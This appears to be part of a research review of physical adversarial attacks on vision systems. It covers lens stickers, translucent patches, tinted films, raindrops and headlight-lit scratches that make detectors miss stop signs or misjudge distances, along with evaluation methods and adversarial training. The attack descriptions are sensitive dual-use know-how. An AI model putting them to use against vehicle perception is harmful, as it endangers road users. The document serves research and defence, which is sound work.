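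Boloor and colleagues also argue that a sticker will be noticed because the camera starts making mistakes all the time. How soon it is noticed depends on whether it also causes other objects to be misclassified. Li and colleagues optimised each sticker for a single class and report its effect only on that class. A sticker that affects only keyboards could go unnoticed for a long time in a place with few keyboards, while one that also affects other objects would soon be noticed.

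Software could also look for the spots, because they stay in the same place while the scene changes. Gu and colleagues averaged 7,200 frames from a five-minute video taken through a dirty lens, used the averages to work out how much light the dirt blocked and added at each pixel, and then cleaned up individual frames. The same approach should work on a sticker, since no dot is completely opaque in the picture. For the red dot on blue sky, an operator who knows the dot's opacity and colour can recover the original red value as (0.66 − 0.3 × 0.80) / 0.7 = 0.60. Gu and colleagues tested their method on dust, fingerprints and raindrops and judged it by how the pictures looked, so its effect on a classifier's labels has yet to be measured.

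## Other ways of tampering with a camera's optics

The dot sticker fools a classifier, but a car's camera usually feeds an object detector. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021), in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a lens sticker that makes a detector miss stop signs while still detecting most cars, people and traffic lights.

### Hiding one class from a detector

The patch is a piece of clear film printed with eight blurred, translucent ovals. For each candidate box, the detector under attack, YOLOv5, multiplies two probabilities: that the box contains an object, and that the object is a stop sign. In the physical tests, a detection counted only if the product reached 0.4. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, a detection, while 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, a miss. The search for the ovals minimises

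0.74 × confidence + 0.15 × overlap + 0.10 × side effects + 0.01 × unprintability.

- Confidence is the product of the two probabilities for stop signs.
- Overlap is the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. Lowering it pushes the detector's box off the sign.
- Side effects are the average change in the detector's confidence for all the other classes.
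- Unprintability is the distance from each oval's colour to the nearest colour a printer can make.

The third term is the main difference from the dot sticker, which Li and colleagues optimised and tested on one class at a time. Zolfi and colleagues also let each oval's size and slant vary, and moved the ovals by gradient steps instead of trying every point on a grid. But they chose the ovals' opacity and softness by hand, whereas Li and colleagues fitted these values to photographs of printed dots.

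In tests on image files, the patch cut the detector's average precision for stop signs from 95.2% to 52.7%. Average precision combines the share of signs found with the share of detections that are right. For the other classes, average precision fell from 100% to 82.7%. It started at 100% because the detector's own output on clean images served as the correct answer. The same patch cut average precision for stop signs from 94.3% to 54.5% on Faster R-CNN, a detector that the search had not used.

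For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues stuck printed patches on a webcam and filmed a computer screen showing driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that the detector missed, out of those it found without a patch.

| Patch on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
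| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random ovals are the control that the dot-sticker experiments lacked. They caused about half as many missed stop signs as ovals with chosen places and colours, and nearly as much damage to other classes, so any eight blobs on the lens would be a problem. In most scenes the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have little time to brake.

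Zolfi and colleagues also put coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign, and with a cyan film, its screen showed a red traffic light as green. These were plain films, which ruin detection in general, so the demonstration is not evidence that the optimised patch would work on a Tesla.

### A mask inside the lens

Boloor and colleagues studied a patterned mask placed in the lens's aperture, where nobody can see it from outside. An out-of-focus point of light spreads into a small copy of the aperture's shape, normally a disc or a polygon. The mask changes that shape, which alters how the whole picture blurs. Each pixel in the blurred picture is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, with weights that add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 applied to pixels of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 give 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.20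 = 0.48.

The mask is meant to strengthen an adversarial patch in the scene, so that the attacker can use a smaller patch, while doing little on its own. Boloor and colleagues call this an optical trojan. They optimised the mask and patches together, with a penalty for errors on pictures without a patch. In six attacks between pairs of classes (German shepherd, tabby cat and garbage truck), a 20-by-20-pixel patch produced the chosen label 31% of the time on average with a normal lens and 44% with the mask. The gain ranged from 3 percentage points (dog to cat) to 26 (dog to truck). The mask also lowered accuracy on pictures without a patch from 74% to 67%.

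These experiments were all simulated, and the attacker designed a separate patch for each picture. The results therefore do not show whether a real mask would help a printed patch seen from changing angles.

### Coloured films

A film in front of the lens tints the whole picture evenly. In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) used only the model's confidence scores to search for the colour and strength of tint that would make a ResNet-50 classifier fail. They succeeded on 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

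That figure overstates what one film can do, because the search could pick a different film for every picture. Their test of 27 fixed films on 50,000 pictures is a better guide. The most harmful film, a magenta one, cut accuracy from 85.8% to 49.3%. With real films, the attack succeeded in 80.8% of 26 indoor cases and 86.7% of 105 outdoor cases, but the outdoor cases covered only three kinds of object.

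Increasing the film's intensity from 0.1, where it is nearly clear, to 0.7 raised the attack's success rate from 15.8% to 92.4%. Hu and Shi concede that the resulting pictures may be less stealthy than stickers on a sign, and compare the pictures to photographs taken in haze.

### Imitation and real raindrops

Raindrops blur the parts of the picture behind them. In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) simulated drops and searched for the positions that caused the most errors across a class of objects. Of the pictures that the VGG-19 network had originally classified correctly, it still classified 59% correctly with 20 drops and 39% with 40. In one comparison, accuracy was 97% with randomly placed drops and 40% with chosen positions, but a single random arrangement is weak evidence that natural rain is harmless.

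Guesmi and colleagues propose printing the drops on a translucent sticker, but their results come from drops drawn in software. A water drop bends light, while printed ink mostly blocks or tints it, so a printed sticker might not reproduce the blur at all.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, sprayed real water drops on a sheet of glass and moved it about in front of a camera filming pictures on a screen. They recorded five seconds of video per picture. At least one frame fooled the classifier for 92% of pictures in an ImageNet-style set, 54% of Chinese road signs and 59% of German ones. This test favours the attack, since a five-second video at 30 frames per second gives the classifier 150 chances to fail. A system that takes a vote over many frames might make far fewer mistakes.

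### Scratches that work only in bright light

Some cameras also supply images to software that estimates distance. A single picture doesn't determine how far away things are, so depth models rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) disturbs these estimates by adding a concave or convex lens to the camera. SLASH, an attack by He et al., disturbs them with scratches.

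A scratch on the lens or its cover has little effect in ordinary light. When a compact bright source such as a headlight shines on it, the scratch scatters some of the light, mainly along one direction. The scratch is far out of focus, so the scattered light appears as a long soft streak, whose position depends on both the scratch and the light source. If the light comes from the vehicle ahead, the streak can fall across that vehicle and follow it from frame to frame, disturbing the cues the depth model uses.

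He and colleagues first simulated the streaks on 892 frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings with distances measured by lidar (laser ranging). They calculated the shift in estimated distance as the scratched-lens estimate minus the clean-lens estimate, divided by the true distance. If a car is 20 metres away and the estimate drops from 21 metres to 15, the shift is −30%.

The largest shifts made vehicles appear 32% closer or 36% farther away. Both occurred at night, but on different models. On the model with the 36% shift, vehicles could be made to appear only 9% closer. Random scratches had much less effect, shifting apparent distance by an average of at most 8% on any of the three depth models.

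These headline figures also come from scratches optimised on the same frames used to test them. A real attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles the camera will film. In a separate test on unseen scenes and vehicles, at similar distances and angles, the corresponding shifts were 12% closer and 22% farther. Across all models and conditions, between 24% and 92% of the effect remained. Software that detects vehicles as three-dimensional boxes was harder to mislead, with shifts of at most 8.5%.

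For the physical test, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one, and filmed a white car driving towards them. They had no lidar, so they used the distance estimate from the clean camera as the reference. The effect was strongest at 15 to 30 metres. In the most extreme case, the estimated distance was about 26 metres through the scratched cover and about 20 through the clean one. With the same scratched cover but the car's lights off at night, the average shift was 0.1% on one model and −1.6% on another, which is good evidence that the effect needs both the light and the scratch.

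A scratch is suited to a particular range of distances and angles, and the attack fails when enough other lights produce streaks that cover the vehicle. The physical tests used one target car and cameras with exposed covers. He and colleagues have not tested cameras mounted behind a windscreen or measured how a car would respond to a wrong distance estimate.

### Is a lens sticker conspicuous?

Li and colleagues call their dot sticker inconspicuous, while He and colleagues call it conspicuous, partly because they have different observers in mind. Li and colleagues mean that it is inconspicuous to someone watching the camera's pictures, and they offer example images and a video in which the dots appear as faint blurs. He and colleagues point out that the same marks appear in every frame, and that an inspector would find an unfamiliar sheet stuck to the lens.

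Neither side ran tests with human observers. He and colleagues measured how much their own streaks change the picture, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two pictures have more similar pixel values. On one model, the averages ranged from 27 to 34 decibels. They give no such figure for the sticker, and the measure doesn't show whether a viewer would notice a streak or find it suspicious. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, repeats the word "inconspicuous" for the sticker without adding evidence.

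He and colleagues' argument is stronger for the camera itself than for the pictures. A bright streak across a car may be more noticeable, while it lasts, than a few faint spots that never move.

### What a defender can check

Looking at the lens is the simplest check, and should reveal a sticker or film. He et al. expect a scratch to go unnoticed unless someone inspects the lens closely in good light, but they did not test this with inspectors. To detect masks inside the lens, Boloor et al. propose photographing a calibration target to measure the lens's blur, then comparing that blur with a smooth bell-shaped one. Normal apertures produce blur much closer to the bell shape than masks do, and one threshold separated every normal lens from every tampered one. However, they set the threshold using the same simulated lenses they tested it on, and none of the masks had been designed to evade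 the check.

Averaging many frames, as Gu and colleagues did for dirty lenses, should locate ovals as well as dots. None of the sticker studies tested this method, and Zolfi and colleagues leave countermeasures to future work. It would probably miss a scratch, because the streak moves with the headlights and vanishes when they are off. An even tint has no edges to detect, but a lasting colour cast might reveal it.

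A second camera helps only if the system uses it well. He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one half of a commercial stereo camera, which works out depth by matching two views. The camera then reported a solid surface about 2 metres away when the true distance was 21 metres. Comparing separate estimates from two cameras might work better, since the researchers measured the attack that way. An alarm based on this comparison would need some tolerance, because at night the estimates from even two clean cameras differed by 3% to 6% on average. Lidar or radar could provide another comparison. He and colleagues did not test either comparison as a defence.

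Cleaning up the image has done little against scratches at night. Two programs that remove lens flare reduced a simulated 23.0% shift only to 21.5% and 19.6%. They did better by day, leaving 30% to 45% of the shift, but one of them also erased real headlights. The programs raised the processing time per frame from about 15 milliseconds to 50 and 170. A common contrast-enhancement method increased the shift from one attack, from 32.4% to 37.8%. For imitation raindrops, Guesmi and colleagues suggest a network that removes the drops but did not build one.

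The last option is to train the model on altered pictures. Liu and colleagues did this with simulated drops, and the success rates of real drops fell from 92% to 69%, from 54% to 27% and from 59% to 37%. When they searched for new simulated drops against the retrained networks, those drops fooled the networks on 18.2% to 29.0% of pictures, compared with 64.5% to 72.6% before retraining. Hu and Shi report over 95% accuracy on tinted pictures after similar training, but this is higher than the original network's accuracy on untinted pictures, so they may have tested on pictures used in training. They report no search for new films against the retrained network. Retraining did not help against scratches. When He and colleagues optimised new scratches against the retrained model, the night-time shift towards the camera was 33.5%, compared with 32.4% before retraining.

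## Measuring whether a physical attack works beyond one view

A printed patch stays the same once an attacker has put it up, but the lighting and the camera's distance and angle vary. The patch's measured success rate therefore depends on which pictures the tester takes.

Suppose a patch on a road sign fools a classifier in 90% of frontal frames and 5% of oblique ones. If a share p of the frames is frontal, the overall success rate is

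0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p).

That gives 73% when four fifths of the frames are frontal, 47.5% when half are, and 22% when one fifth are.

A tester can change this mix without meaning to. If the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and a view counts as oblique beyond 15 degrees, the view becomes oblique about 11 metres from the sign. A car that films at a steady speed from 50 metres to 5 metres records 86% frontal frames, and the success rate is 78%. If filming starts at 20 metres, only 59% of the frames are frontal and the rate drops to 55%. Li and colleagues' lens-sticker results have the same problem, because they report one total per video for all angles and distances.

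### What a test has to report

A useful report on a physical attack covers at least the following:

- the success rate for each band of distance and angle, with the number of pictures in each;
- the light, preferably measured with a meter;
- the camera, its resolution and any cropping of the pictures;
- the model's accuracy on the same object, from the same positions, without the patch;
- the result with a harmless object of the same size, such as a plain grey square, in the patch's place;
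- the number of separate objects, places and runs, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

Accuracy without the patch matters because models make some mistakes anyway. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) reports that one sign detector, YOLOF, missed 18.5% of signs with no patch and 33.7% with a 10-inch square patch, so more than half of the misses with the patch would probably have happened without it. To exclude such misses, the paper calculates the attack's success rate using only signs that the detector found without a patch.

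Putting a harmless object on the sign shows how many errors come from covering part of it. Suppose a detector misses a bare sign 10% of the time, a sign with a grey square 25% of the time, and a sign with the adversarial patch 60% of the time. The patch's pattern then accounts for 35 percentage points of the increase. In driving-simulator tests, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that even random patches caused some wrong detections. Some recent work includes such controls. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares its patches with grey, white and random-noise ones.

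### Photographs, pasted patches and simulators

Testers have four main ways to find out how a patch behaves across views.

| Test | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of printed patches | Real printing, light and cameras | Most combinations of distance and angle, because each picture takes work |
| Patches pasted into photographs | Thousands of real scenes at low cost | Printing, and often the right light and angle |
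| Driving simulators | One factor at a time, and the response of a whole car | The look of real places and materials |
| Reconstructed scenes | One patch in one real place, from any viewpoint | Changes in light and weather |

For *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues had twenty volunteers take 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. Each patch was meant to make an object detector report something that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into ordinary photographs, where they worked much better than in print.

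Much of that gap comes from patch size. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones usually filled about 2%. Braunegg and colleagues give separate success rates for small, medium and large patches, so the pasted results can be recalculated using the photographs' mix of sizes. The table shows how often each detector reported the attacker's chosen object when the patch was designed for that detector.

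| Detector | Pasted, as reported | Pasted, with the photographs' mix of sizes | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% | 3% |

The middle column is rough because the size bands are broad and few photographs show large patches. Still, it suggests that printing and photography weakened these patches much less than the headline comparison implies.

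Only 15 of the photographs show a patch from more than 45 degrees to the side, so they provide little evidence about steep angles. They also lack a harmless control. The detectors often reported an object other than the chosen one, and "kite" was a common answer. A plain, brightly coloured square might have produced that answer too.

REAP is a collection of 14,651 real signs in street photographs, with software that draws a patch onto each one. *AdvScene* groups it with benchmarks of real captures, but its patches are digital. The software tilts the patch to match the sign and adjusts its light with the formula

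new value = α × patch value + β,

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. On a sign in shade, α might be 0.4 and β 0.1, so white drops from 1 to 0.5 and black rises from 0 to 0.1.

These adjustments for angle and light can greatly lower the measured success rate. In a simpler test by Hingun and colleagues, which pasted a drawing of a sign at random onto backgrounds, a 10-inch patch succeeded against YOLOF 88.6% of the time. On real signs with matched angle and light, it succeeded 38.9% of the time. For two patches of 10 by 20 inches, the rate fell less, from 100% to 86.1%. Light mattered more than angle, and leaving out the light adjustment raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

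To check how realistic the software-drawn patches were, the team photographed each of 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs of pictures. They compared the printed patches' corner positions and pixel values with those of the drawn ones, but did not compare how often each version fooled a detector.

Simulators give the most control. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to vary seven factors separately, including distance, rain, fog and how much of the patch was hidden. But simulated images are less realistic. Detectors trained on real pictures do worse on CARLA's images, and its daytime lighting washes out the colours of patches.

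A simulator can also show whether a fooled model leads to a driving error. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) calls this a system-level test, and a test of the detector alone a model-level test. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran system-level tests on three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Patches that made the car stop often worked on more than one program. Steering a car off course was harder, because the rest of the program could override a fooled vision model. Two of the programs, for example, ignore the model's planned path if it points too far from the next GPS target, and steer towards the target instead.

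### Putting a patch into a reconstructed scene

*AdvScene*, from May 2026, combines a real place with free movement of the camera. It relies on 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software can draw the blobs as they would look from any position. The method has four stages:

1. Photograph the clean scene from many positions and build the 3D model.
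2. Choose one view, called the anchor view, and design a patch for it with an existing attack.
3. Put the patch into the 3D model.
4. Draw the scene from many positions, with and without the patch, and run the classifier or detector on the pictures.

Stage 3 is difficult because only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like. Many 3D arrangements would match that one view, including a patch floating in front of the object. The method recolours the existing blobs on the object's surface without moving them. It then adds new blobs to represent the patch's fine detail. These start on a plane fitted to the front of the object, and the method limits how far they can move.

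An optimiser adjusts the blobs until the anchor view matches the attacked picture inside the patch and the clean scene outside it. Other views have no attacked picture to match, so the optimiser penalises any change outside the area where the patch should appear.

The result of stage 4 is the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds:

E = {θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1}.

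Here θ is one combination of camera direction, camera position relative to the object, and lens settings such as zoom. Θ is the full range tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In practice, the tester samples many conditions and reports a success rate for each band.

### The check against seven real scenes

To test the method, the researchers printed patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book. They took about 305 pictures per scene, worked out the camera's position for each, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. For comparison, they pasted a flat copy of the patch, reshaped to fit each view, onto the clean scene. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

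| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
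| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

The paper's main result is 99.30% agreement with the printed patches for the reconstruction, against 93.54% for pasted patches. Agreement here means 100% minus the difference between two overall success rates, not the share of individual pictures that gave the same result. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so pasted patches score 93.54% despite being wrong by 60 percentage points in one band. Random guesses that predicted success 45% of the time would score close to 100%, because the printed patches' overall success rate is about 45%.

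The results by band are better evidence, and within 3 metres they clearly favour the reconstruction. Pasted patches are least accurate at close range and steep angles, where they predict success 59.9% of the time but the printed patch almost never works. *AdvScene* attributes this to the flat copy keeping its front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when viewed at an angle. A patch 200 pixels wide from the front is about 68 pixels wide from 70 degrees to the side, and parts of it may be hidden.

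A steep viewing angle doesn't always defeat a patch. At 1 to 3 metres, the printed patches worked best beyond 45 degrees. The test used only seven objects, however, so different objects may dominate the results at different angles.

Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimates the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 points, a larger error than with the pasted patches. The researchers suggest that small errors in the 3D model matter more when the object fills fewer pixels.

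### Results on 59 objects and 28 driving scenes

The larger tests used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects photographed from all sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving recordings. Each scene provided 2,457 views, made by varying nine aspects of the camera one at a time. All the patches were digital.

On CO3D, targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view, and their success dropped off sharply as the camera moved away or turned. Rotating the picture in its own plane barely weakened them, because the patch kept its size and shape. Larger patches succeeded more often but failed at similar distances and angles. Targeted patches designed for one scene worked barely better than no patch when moved to the same kind of object in another scene.

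In the Waymo scenes, the patches were meant to hide signs from two detectors. Moving the camera one way weakened the attack more than moving it the other way, because a car sees roadside signs from one side. The two detectors also failed under different conditions. These results are less certain than those on CO3D, because a car is usually more than 3 metres from a sign and the reconstruction was least accurate at those distances.

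For attacks that don't aim at a chosen label, the researchers subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the failure rate with one. This corrects for the model's ordinary mistakes but not for the effect of covering part of the object. Correcting for that would require testing a harmless patch.

Patches made without expectation over transformation, which averages over simulated views, worked almost only near the anchor view. Most of the benefit of this averaging came from simulating changes in position, angle and size, while simulating only blur and noise gave almost none. Penalising unprintable colours made little difference, but nobody printed the patches, so this test could hardly have shown a benefit.

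### Sign recognition in commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, including RP2, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The stickers were meant to stop each car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the team designed the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the clean signs every time.

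The team tried 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, with three runs each. Twenty-eight failed in every run, and the two that succeeded in every run both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models. The reported rates also predicted poorly which attack would work. An attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while RP2, at 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported consistent success on one commercial car, so individual cars can be vulnerable even if most are not.

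One reason for the difference is that some cars keep a sign in memory after recognising it. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to be recognised only once.

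Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. They divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack's success rate in segment i is fᵢ, then

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

chance of showing a fake one = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If the approach has four frontal segments and one oblique segment, the patch that works in 90% of frontal frames and 5% of oblique ones has an average success rate of 73%. But its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. A fake sign with the same rates would almost certainly succeed in at least one segment. These calculations treat the segments as independent. The same sunlight and print affect all of them, so the chance of hiding the sign could be somewhat higher, but it can't exceed the 5% of the worst segment.

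RP2 shows the same pattern when the attacker has the detector's weights. It hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8%, and its chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory is 6.6% according to the formula.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it recognised the stop sign despite all six stickers, and the car that two stickers fooled has it. Poor transfer to unfamiliar models probably explains much of the rest, but only the carmakers can check.

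Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out occasional success. A sticker that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. But the attack failed in all 84 runs, so it is unlikely that many of the 28 combinations work that often. The team did not test fake signs on the cars, and memory should make those attacks easier.

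## Training classifiers to resist attacks

When Papernot and colleagues retrained a network on 18,000 adversarial digits, the saliency-map attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. They had made those examples before retraining, and the new network had weaknesses of its own. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues set it up, repeats the attack throughout training. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

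average over images x of { max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) },

where r is the perturbation, ε the budget, y the correct class and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever that search finds:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD against the current weights to find, for each image, a change within the budget that gives a high loss.
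3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered images with respect to the weights, using the correct labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Take the next batch and search again, because the weights have changed.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) train with ten PGD steps of size 2, within a total budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. PGD finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a stronger attack may still fool the trained network.

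### The trade-off term in TRADES

Step 3 uses only altered images, so nothing in it directly rewards accuracy on ordinary ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a method that splits the loss in two:

L(prediction on x, y) + β × max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL(prediction on x, prediction on x + r).

The first term rewards the correct answer on the ordinary image, and the second penalises any change in the prediction under attack. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match.

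Suppose a network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and an attack moves both to 0.5. The first term is −log 0.8, or 0.22, and the divergence is 0.19. The total is 0.42 with β at 1, and 1.19 with β at 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use. A higher β therefore gives steady predictions more weight in training relative to correct ones.

According to *Auto-ART* (2026), later work found that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, so a good score against PGD alone is not enough evidence that the training worked.

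### What it costs

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole of training.

The network also makes more mistakes on ordinary images, because it can no longer rely on the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.02 brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs. An attacker who can change a pixel by up to 0.031 can reverse that difference, so the network learns to ignore it.

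*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared each of 186 robust networks with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 of its comparisons pair networks of the same design, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons pair networks whose designs are only similar.

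The best robust networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images, but the loss still matters. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.7% of these images right, while the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5%, so the robust network makes more than ten times as many mistakes.

### The scores in late 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep a public leaderboard of robust networks called *RobustBench*. They score entries with AutoAttack and also accept results from stronger attacks that other people submit.

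| Data and budget (0-to-255 scale) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Best robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4 | Best robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4 | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The ordinary networks in the table are older designs, which is why one of them does worse than a robust network even without an attack. Adversarial training works against the attacks it prepares a network for, but the best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when they are changed in ways most people would barely notice.

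In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the leaderboard's newest network dated from 2024. Some of his accuracy figures are higher than the leaderboard's. For example, he gives 75.28% for MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench lists at 73.10%. The lower figure is safer to use because RobustBench is meant to show the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached.

The leaderboard's table also leaves out a much better ImageNet result. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. To reduce the computation, they trained first on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy under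 PGD by 2.0 points.

Small differences between ImageNet scores mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a network that appears to be the one RobustBench lists at 59.56%. The 62.3% figure comes from 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about three points.

### More images and larger networks

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training on more images. The table covers one family of networks, the WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width.

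| Year | Training images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 only | 70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Extra real images | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Generated images | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better generated images | 28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 2023 | Better generated images | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

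Extra real images added almost nine points to the same design. Images generated by a program trained on CIFAR-10 did about as well, and better generators then added several more points. Going from the smaller network to the larger one in 2023 added 3.4 points. Training methods also changed between years, so comparisons within a single year are the most reliable.

A larger network helps only if it is trained on enough images. Bartoldson and colleagues used as much computation as the 2023 record, but trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59%.

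They also fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, number of images and image quality. In these formulas, accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast is a rough guide at best, because it extrapolates to a billion times more computation than they used, but it suggests that scaling up current methods won't be enough to solve the problem.

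### Where people and robust networks disagree

Part of the remaining gap comes from attacked images that no longer clearly show their original class. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team, along with GPT-4, examined the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. By the team's rule, 727 of these fell into this group. Some had become blurs, and others looked like a different animal. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's accuracy on attacked images from 73.71% to 79.49%.

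If people could correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, their average score on the full set would be about 90%, close to where the formulas level off. The match may be luck, since only three people took part, all from the team that made the prediction. Still, a budget of 8 was supposed to be too small to change an image's correct label, and for a robust network it sometimes isn't. Subtler changes no longer fool such a network, so the attack has to change what the picture shows.

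A robust network doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet networks confidently give different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the images made to split it from another network, each network agreed with people about half the time. The design nearly guarantees this result, because whenever a person picks one of the two answers, one network agrees with that person and the other doesn't. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

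### Training against few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training also works for attacks that change a few pixels, using Sparse-PGD to find the adversarial examples. The basic version is called sAT, and the version with the TRADES loss is called sTRADES. Both use 20 attack steps per batch and train against changes to 120 pixels to resist changes to 20 pixels.

Cutting the search to one step would save most of the time, but it makes the network much less robust. Zhong and colleagues found that robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. The sAT network had learned to resist only the one-step attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. This can also happen with attacks that change every pixel faintly. Known remedies such as adjusting the step size help in that case but not here, because the one-step attack picks the wrong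 pixels.

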